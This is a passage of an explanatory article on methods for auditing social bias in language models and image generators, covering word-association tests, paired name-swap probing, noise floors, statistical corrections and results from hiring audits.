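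In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. This link may be somewhat inflated, because both tasks were in the same prompt and covered matching topics. GPT-4 also made fewer biased decisions when the prompt described one person and asked for a yes or no. Sun, Mao and colleagues propose in *Aligned but Blind* (2025) that safety training contributes to the hidden associations by making models less sensitive to race. A model that does not treat "black" as a racial term would not avoid the stereotype.

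*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on models available in 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes. The paper tested each model with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before answering.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
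| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative associations of the word "cause". This suggests that the drop comes from what some models learned about social bias in training rather than from a general weakening of word associations. It remains unclear whether a lower score on this test means fairer decisions.

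### Open-ended stories and letters

All of these tests start from stereotypes the researchers already had in mind. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026) instead collected whatever descriptions a model attached to each group. The researchers had three small open models write stories of up to ten sentences set in 87 everyday places. In the main design, each story had two characters from different groups, which gave 8,700 stories for gender and 10,440 each for race and religion.

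Another language model, Qwen3-32B, listed each character's main traits and split compound descriptions into single ones, and a separate program merged those with similar meanings. The researchers kept a trait for a group if its frequency differed significantly between groups (p < 0.05) and its distinctiveness was above zero:

distinctiveness = (stories that give the trait to this group − stories that give it to the group with the fewest) ÷ all stories about this group

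Finally, Qwen3-32B removed traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women. In a check of 50 stories, the extraction step found 99% of the traits that human readers listed, and 93% of the traits it extracted were correct.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the method found 277 associations for women and 167 for men. Women were more often nervous or anxious in stories about healthcare and law, while men in healthcare stories more often supported a friend. But when women appeared alone, "determined" was among their strongest associations. The method also found links that a preset list might have missed, such as Black characters as entrepreneurs and Asian characters as medical professionals. Prompts for stories with conflict or disappointment raised the totals to 524 for women and 329 for men.

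These totals are a poor measure of how biased a model is. The formula compares a group only with the group that has the trait least often, so one trait can count as distinctive for several groups. "Nostalgic", for instance, was among the top associations for both white and Asian characters. Also, about one in twenty traits with no real link to any group would pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The method is more useful for finding associations to investigate than for ranking models.

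Reference letters allow a tighter comparison, because the auditor can keep the candidate's achievements the same and change only the name. The auditor then counts how often the letters for each group praise ability or leadership, and how often warmth or helpfulness. A difference between groups would matter more in a letter than in a story, since an employer may act on the letter.

### Counting people in generated images

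For images, the auditor writes prompts that name an occupation but no gender, generates many pictures for each prompt, and labels the perceived gender of the person shown, since a generated person has no gender identity. Human raters can do the labelling, but large audits usually rely on software, which can misclassify faces, so auditors need to check its labels against human judgement.

Skin tone is harder to measure because warm lighting or make-up changes the colour of the pixels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* uses the background to correct each picture's colour balance and excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It then finds the main colours in the remaining skin and matches their average to the nearest shade on a standard scale, such as the ten-shade Monk scale. Blush on the cheeks can still make the measured skin tone darker.

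Early audits, including one from 2023 that covered 150 occupations, found that image generators mostly drew white men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on 20 occupations with 8,000 images. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, 81% in SDXL and 70% in SD 3 Medium. Even in ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female, 58% of the people were men.

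*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators with 75 prompts each. Men appeared in 93% of images for stereotypically male occupations, 68% for neutral ones and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones, compared with US workforce averages of 81%, 50% and 17%. Contreras, whose company makes the testing tool, describes this as amplifying stereotypes. The averages look more like a general shift towards men, because amplification should have made the share of men in stereotypically female occupations lower than in the workforce, and it was slightly higher.

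The share of men ranged from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3, each with a margin of error of about 11 points. An overall share near 50% does not rule out stereotypes, since a generator could reach it even if it drew every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman.

Other recent results also differ sharply between systems:

- *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two generators in January 2026 with phrases such as "a person" and no occupation. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 71% of images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 94%. About 96% of the people from each were white, according to the labelling software. Wording mattered too: GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone".
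- *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two generators with Finnish employment figures. In gender-balanced occupations, women made up 48% of the people drawn by Ideogram and 3% of those drawn by OpenAI's DALL·E 3.
- *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), from October 2026, reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations.
- *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that light skin dominated in most of the 12 occupations it tested.

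### Choosing a baseline

Whether a count shows a skew, and in which direction, depends on what the auditor compares it with. For *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 images of North American eye doctors from four generators in September 2024 and found that 69% showed men.

| Baseline | Men (%) | Skew in the generated images |
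| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 50 | 19 points towards men |
| US workforce | 73 | 4 points towards women |
| Canadian workforce | 71 | 2 points towards women |
| Web image search | 64 | 5 points towards men |

The generators also varied around the average. Grok-2 drew 84% men and DALL·E 3 drew 79%, both above the workforce share, while Midjourney drew 57% and Firefly 54%.

The case for equal shares is that a user who prompts for "an ophthalmologist" has not asked for a typical one, and that pictures influence who feels a profession is open to them. But equal shares would misinform a user who wanted to see the profession as it is. They would also require half of all generated construction workers to be women, while women make up about 4% of construction workers in the US.

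Labour statistics are a suitable benchmark for images meant to be realistic, but the auditor has to choose the right ones. *Generative AI in Medicine* found that generated images partly matched the current physician workforce, but in most specialties they significantly underrepresented women compared with doctors in training. Job titles can also be ambiguous. Gupta and Brown note that women make up about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so the right figure for "cleaner" depends on which job is meant. The choice of benchmark makes little difference for some systems. *Seeing Is Believing?* found that men made up 82% of the specialty doctors drawn by two generators, far above both an equal share and the 47% in NHS England's data.

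Training data is the right baseline for testing whether a model adds skew. A model that always drew the most common kind of person would turn a 60% majority in its data into 100% of its output. But output that matches the training data isn't necessarily acceptable, because the data may already be skewed. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so auditors may have to use web searches as a rough substitute, and the search engine affects which images they find.

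The baseline should depend on what the images are for. A careers brochure might aim for equal shares of each group, while an illustration of today's workforce should follow labour statistics. If auditors publish the raw shares for each occupation, readers can apply a different baseline.

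## How counterfactual probing works

Counterfactual probing tests whether a model would treat a particular person differently because of their group, which a count of stereotypes cannot show. The auditor writes a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for a cue that signals group membership, such as a name or a pronoun, and sends both to the model. If the decisions differ, the cause is either the cue or chance.

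### From employers to models

Economists developed the method to study employers. In some early studies, researchers sent matched actors of different races to apply for the same jobs. Critics objected that the actors differed in more than race, and that because they knew the purpose of the study, they could behave in ways that produced the expected result. Written applications avoid both problems.

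For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent four résumés per ad, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. For about 88% of ads, employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody. White-named applicants did better in 111 of the remaining ads and Black-named applicants in 46, so the overall gap is the net of results in both directions.

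Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but only because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women. An auditor who pools results from several models could similarly miss skews that cancel out.

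An auditor can make a closer comparison with a model than with an employer. A model normally keeps no memory between separate requests, so the auditor can send it the same résumé twice and change only the name. An employer would notice the duplicate, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent different résumés and relied on random assignment. Testing models is also cheap. For an audit of 17 models in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid less than $15 for the responses they bought from hosted models.

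### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with base cases, which are inputs that do not yet signal a group. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit of fourteen language models, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) generated four fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings. Real applications are more lifelike, but clues to the applicant's group are hard to remove. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife from applications for teaching jobs, as described in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender from the redacted text almost as well as from the original. The remaining clues may contradict the name the auditor adds.

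Base cases also have to allow the model's answers to differ between groups. In a pilot, Young and Matthews gave four models medical cases that included the patient's own pain rating, and asked for each model's assessment. Two of the models copied the patient's number every time, so no skew could appear, and the researchers removed the rating. Similarly, no skew would appear if a model accepted every candidate, so borderline candidates are more informative than excellent or hopeless ones.

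Next, the auditor chooses cues and attaches them to the base cases. Every group's cues must appear on the same cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that they broke this rule in one part of their hiring audit. The applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for those with white names. A reworded instruction then seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

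The auditor then holds the prompt and the model's settings constant. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Even a small difference between prompts or settings can spoil the comparison. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) set aside two apparent effects in a pilot of a medical audit because the reference patient's prompt had extra wording at one step.

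Auditors normally send each member of a pair to the model in a separate request, because showing them together reveals the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models four copies of one application that differed only in name, the models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In rankings of four candidates of varying quality, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, so auditors who use rankings have to rotate the order.

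Finally, the auditor compares the answers within each pair. If either answer is unreadable, the auditor drops the pair, and should check that unreadable answers are not more common for one group.

### What each cue carries

Names are a natural cue because real applications contain them. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to find first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but which many people did not perceive as Black.

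A name can also suggest social class, age or foreign birth. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by comparing callback rates with the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship. But in *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how names are perceived and found that perceived social class tracked race. They conclude that any disparity they measure is a response to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

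Individual names can also have their own effects, so an auditor needs several per group. In Young and Matthews' audit, Google's gemma3 model rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. The audit used two names for white men, and the other groups averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker on a ten-point scale but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of one name for a skew between groups. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty names for each combination of race and gender.

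Pronouns and titles signal gender with fewer unrelated associations than names do, but they don't signal race. The auditor has to change all of them consistently, including those in quoted speech.

A stated label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", makes the group clear. But like a direct question about prejudice, it may prompt more guarded behaviour than an ordinary application would. It also changes the prompt's wording. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the group, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every label the same number of words and designed control versions with an irrelevant attribute or a rare word. If these controls change the answer as often as race does, the model is probably just sensitive to wording.

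A message's dialect can signal the writer's race even when the message doesn't mention race. Young and Matthews cite work in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. An auditor can write the same message in, for example, African American English and Standard American English. But the two versions may also differ in formality and suggest different regions or levels of schooling, and a model may understand one of them less well.

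For models that take images as input, the auditor can edit a face to change its apparent sex or race while keeping the pose, clothes and background the same. The edit may also change the lighting, apparent age, hairstyle or expression. Human raters can check for these changes. The auditor can also make an equally large edit that doesn't change the apparent sex or race, and see whether the model's answer still changes.

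The model has to detect the cue for the probe to work. Gaebler and colleagues asked eleven models to state the race and gender of their constructed applicants. Some weaker models refused or produced nonsense, but when the models answered, they nearly always gave the intended group. Without this check, an auditor could mistake a model's failure to detect the cue for equal treatment. Different cues for the same group can also lead to different conclusions, so a result holds only for the cues tested.

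### The net gap and the flip rate

For example, Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, cover 24,024 pairs of candidates, each with one candidate who has a typically white name and one who has a typically Black name.

| Outcome | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same decision for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Only the white-named candidate advanced | 953 |
| Only the Black-named candidate advanced | 443 |

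The pairs with the same decision add equally to both groups' totals, so the difference in selection rates depends only on the other 1,396, which are called discordant pairs:

net gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a gap. If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, the expected split is 698 to 698. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

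(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If there were no skew, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of audits, so 186 is far beyond what chance would produce.

The flip rate is the share of discordant pairs, here 1,396 ÷ 24,024, or 5.8%. It measures how often the decision changed, while the net gap measures how far the changes favoured one group. If the discordant pairs had split 698 to 698, the flip rate would still have been 5.8% but the net gap would have been zero. An even split could occur because the model favoured white names for some jobs and Black names for others, which would matter a great deal to the applicants, or because it answers inconsistently whatever the name. The flip rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

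### The noise floor

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. The noise floor is how often this happens. The auditor measures it by sending each input several times and comparing the answers.

Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that triages patients, orders tests and recommends treatment. They ran 16 fictitious cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 cases with six decisions each gave 4,320 comparisons. The two runs led to different decisions in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

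The rates behind this average vary widely. Decisions about escalating a patient to intensive care changed in 2.2% of comparisons, while warnings about controlled substances changed in 17.9%, possibly because the prompt gave no criteria for issuing them. In 75 of the 96 combinations, the agent gave the same answer all ten times. Across six models, the average noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor developer predicted it. An auditor therefore cannot reuse a noise floor measured on another model or decision.

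An auditor also cannot assume that setting the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero will remove the noise. Gao and colleagues used that setting and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, it eliminated the noise in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but left some in the fourth and in a model they reached through a commercial service. Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 discordant pairs may therefore be noise. But noise alone would not favour one group, so it is a poor explanation for a split of 953 to 443.

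Taking a majority vote over five runs cut the agent's noise floor by 39%. But an auditor who uses voting or changes the temperature is testing a different system unless the deployed one works the same way.

It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the remainder the skew, but this is wrong. Suppose a model says yes to a given case with probability p under one cue and q under another. Then

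noise floor under the first cue = 2p(1 − p)

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

If p is 50% and q is 60%, the noise floors are 50% and 48%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The gap of ten percentage points raises the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence of equal treatment.

Measuring the noise floor for only one group can be worse. A model might accept a white-named candidate half the time, at random, and always accept the same candidate under a Black name. The flip rate and the noise floor for the white name would both be 50%, so an auditor who compared the two would detect no effect of the name, although the net gap is 50 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the noise floor under both cues and using a test that accounts for the direction of the flips, such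 as McNemar's.

The spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups tends to grow with the number of groups compared, even without any skew. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the average difference between the highest and lowest of six fair dice is 4.1. Similarly, Morla and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores without skew, the spread across six demographic groups will on average be about 2.25 times the difference between two identical runs. An early draft of their paper overlooked this and reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The remedy is to compare the six-group spread with the spread across six identical runs.

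### Many tests and repeated cases

An auditor who tests enough models, groups and tasks will find a statistically significant gap by chance. At a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 51% with 14 independent tests and 84% with 36.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For Gao and colleagues' fourteen models, this lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0036. Two of the racial gaps had p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, so they passed the ordinary threshold but not the corrected one. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no skew.)

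The Bonferroni correction makes false alarms rare but misses more real skews. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Vohra and Ravikiran applied to 36 comparisons, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, gives each a looser threshold than the last, from 0.05 × 1/36 to 0.05 × 36/36, and accepts every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. With either method, the auditor should decide which comparisons to count before seeing the results, because dropping non-significant ones afterwards loosens the thresholds and allows more false alarms.

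Many answers can also give false confidence if they come from a few cases. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about two billion data points, enough to make almost any difference look significant. It therefore averages the scores for each entity before testing, so that the sample size is the number of entities. Gao and colleagues had four pairs per job posting, so they repeatedly resampled whole postings. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the GPT-3.5-turbo gap.

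Young and Matthews show that a few cases provide little evidence. They used six cases of their own, each of which could favour one group or the other, giving 2^6 = 64 possible patterns. Even if all six favoured the same group, the p-value would be 2/64, or 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correction for several groups. Running the same six cases more often would not help, so most of their evidence comes from another 50 cases written by a clinician.

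### When an audit finds nothing

A model can have a large skew even when an audit finds no significant gap. Suppose the confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.2 to +0.3 points in one audit and from −8 to +12 in another. Neither result is significant, but only the first rules out a large skew.

One way to tell the two apart is to report the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that the audit would probably have found. Young and Matthews use the standard formula for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold:

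minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

n is the number of independent pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If a model has the same share of discordant pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo, s is about 0.24. If every pair were independent, an audit with 24,024 pairs could detect a gap as small as about 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs, the limit is 2.1 points, about the size of the gap Gao and colleagues found. With 100 pairs, it is 6.7 points, so an auditor would probably have missed that gap.

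The formula assumes that the rest of the audit works. An auditor can test this by planting a disparity of known size in the data, for example by lowering one group's scores, and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in rankings of emergency patients.

| Size planted | Size recovered | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
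| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger planted skews. For the smaller ones, the estimates were close to the planted values but the intervals included zero, so the analysis could have missed a real skew of that size. Planting skews in the results also doesn't test whether the model detected the cue, which needs a separate check.

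An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a skew large enough to matter. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the auditor can call the groups equivalent for the audit's purposes. Vohra and Ravikiran set a margin of 0.067 ranking places, the largest ranking disparity that an earlier audit had reported. Their hiring data ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places, so hiring passed the test. In lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 places.

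A wider margin makes equivalence easier to show. Young and Matthews first used a margin of one point on the ten-point pain scale, which they acknowledge is generous, then also reported results for half a point and a quarter of a point. For decisions about strong opioids, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in their six-case study. They describe this result as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

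### Counterfactual fairness and its critics

Comparing pairs resembles a formal definition of fairness by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For a person with protected attribute a and other features x, the definition requires that for every possible decision y and every alternative attribute a′,

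P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the protected attribute and X is the person's other features. Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, with equations for each link. The analyst first uses the person's actual features to estimate the background factors that the attribute does not affect. The analyst then changes the attribute, recalculates everything that depends on it, and feeds the result to the decision model.

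This recalculation separates the definition from a name swap. Suppose a lender's model ignores names but deducts ten points for living in a certain area, where segregation makes Black applicants more likely to live. Swapping the name on an application doesn't change the address, so it reveals no skew. Under a causal model in which race affects address, a Black applicant from that area might have lived elsewhere if he had been white, and his score would then have been ten points higher. Morla and colleagues therefore describe their name swaps as a test of a surface signal and do not claim to have shown counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

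The answer depends on the accuracy of the causal model. An analyst who left out the link between race and address would judge the same lender fair. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to identify which features a change of attribute would affect, which replaces an explicit causal model with the language model's assumptions. The paper also warns that LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers causal links from data, may be unreliable when an unmeasured factor affects several of the variables.

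Some critics reject the idea of changing the attribute at all. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that a causal model treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces social effects. In their view, many of those effects, such as the roles and expectations attached to women, are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. If so, an analyst cannot change a person's sex and hold the rest fixed, because the rest is partly what sex consists of. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a related argument about race and gender. To say what would have happened if a person had been of another race, an analyst must first say what race is and which facts about the person would stay the same. They conclude that social categories often do not allow such a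 comparison.

An auditor can reply that a paired test changes a signal of race or sex and observes the response, so it does not need to change anyone's actual race or sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise note that, strictly speaking, their results concern how racially distinctive a name sounds. Such a result can still be evidence of discrimination. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence a decision has treated people differently by race, which US employment law forbids. That argument does not depend on any theory of what race is.

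The reply works for paired tests but not for Kusner and colleagues' definition, which requires changing the attribute itself. It also limits what a paired test can establish. The auditor must still decide which features count as signals of race and which count as qualifications, and that choice raises the critics' question again. A test that changes only the name treats address, school and manner of writing as qualifications, so it will miss any skew that works through these proxies.

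## What counterfactual audits of language models have found

Most counterfactual audits of language models concern hiring or medicine. In hiring, models released since 2024 have favoured women more often than men when choosing candidates, but several of them recommend lower pay for women. The results for race are inconsistent. In medicine, some audits find that models often change their answers when the patient's group changes, though much of this variation may be noise.

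### Deciding whom to interview

Gao and colleagues asked fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether a candidate should get a phone screen. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the thirteen later models, seven favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and the other six showed no gap that survived correction for multiple tests. Of the twelve later models with gender results, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, though the smallest of these gaps did not survive correction.

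A high flip rate did not always mean a large net gap. Llama-3.1-8B changed its decision in 13.7% of gender pairs but favoured women by only 0.84 points, while Claude 3 Haiku changed its decision in 10.5% of pairs and favoured women by 5.80 points.

How much a gap matters also depends on how many candidates the model accepts. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25%. If that is the average for both sexes, it accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, for a selection ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. No other ratio in the audit is below 0.93. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its racial gap gives a ratio of 0.98, close to parity, even though the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

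*Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026), an audit of three models, found only very small effects of race and gender on résumé evaluations. An initial check confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. The effects stayed small even when the tests used weaker candidates, a looser prompt and language about culture fit to try to provoke a skew. The exception was the one open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), which reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

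### Scoring candidates and estimating pay

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. They assigned work history, education and skills at random rather than using matched pairs, and in such a large sample the differences in quality average out. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

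Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because Black women's lead over white women offset about half of Black men's deficit. An audit that reported only the average effect of race would have missed most of these differences. When An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

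Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. In further tests on GPT-3.5, this pattern persisted when the prompt told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and also when the researchers replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

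Questions about pay can give the opposite result. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, the same 120 résumés. They asked in separate requests how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with an identical résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. Across all industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

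Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a pay gap of similar size in a much larger audit. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same across versions. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The male versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the female versions' average, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

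These versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name, title and pronouns. The male versions had stereotypically masculine descriptions, such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female versions had "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each style of description in 300 résumés.

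In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models and had no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the HR expert role, they had a detectable effect only in Llama, where they raised it by 2.0%. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in every model and both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

So part of the gap is a response to wording. That part may be defensible, since a "technical lead" may earn more than a "people manager" whoever holds the job. But if women's applications more often use phrases like "people manager" for the same work, the wording is a proxy for gender and the model's response to it still costs women money.

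Racial differences in Keita and colleagues' audit varied much more between models. They are also hard to interpret, because the models often failed to identify which group a version was meant to represent. In a check of four models, only 8% of answers about white candidates identified them as white, mostly because the models answered that they could not determine the group.

### Choosing between two candidates

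Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. The share of CV pairs in which they chose the woman both times was therefore about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times. The preference was stronger in professions that employ more women, which suggests that job stereotypes also played a part.

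The preference nearly vanished when the models rated each CV separately. Women's average rating was slightly higher, but no individual model showed a significant difference. A likely explanation is that a model choosing between two similar CVs has to break a tie, and a name can do that even if it would barely change either CV's rating.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models Rozado tested chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* also found that order effects were generally stronger than preferences for a gender or a name. It found some preferences between individual names as well. For example, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons.

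Merely adding a name to a résumé can also change its rating. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings of the same résumés with and without names. One Claude model rated a well-qualified HR résumé higher when it had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. A Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name. An auditor who compared only the Black-named and nameless versions of that résumé would have reported a skew against Black candidates, even though white names also lowered the rating.

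### The wording of the job advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether a job advert's wording can bring out a skew. The prompt stated a candidate's sex or race, and six small open-weight models rated from 1 to 10 how well the job suited the candidate.

With competitive wording, such as "dominant" or "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. With cooperative wording, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. The gap between the sexes was therefore larger with cooperative wording, which put women 0.42 points ahead, than with competitive wording, which put them 0.13 points behind. Kitahara and Yamaguchi emphasise that competitive wording lowered women's scores, which fell more than men's. The two sets of adverts also had different job titles, but most of the drop for women remained when the models received only the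 descriptions.

For race, they compared adverts that welcomed underrepresented candidates with adverts for the same jobs that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate's stated group | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

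Non-white candidates' scores fell furthest with the "cultural fit" adverts, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as penalising them. This removed most of the advantage these candidates had with inclusive adverts, but white candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds.

*Minimal But Conditional* found much smaller effects when it added similar language, possibly because Kitahara and Yamaguchi used models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

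### Pain treatment

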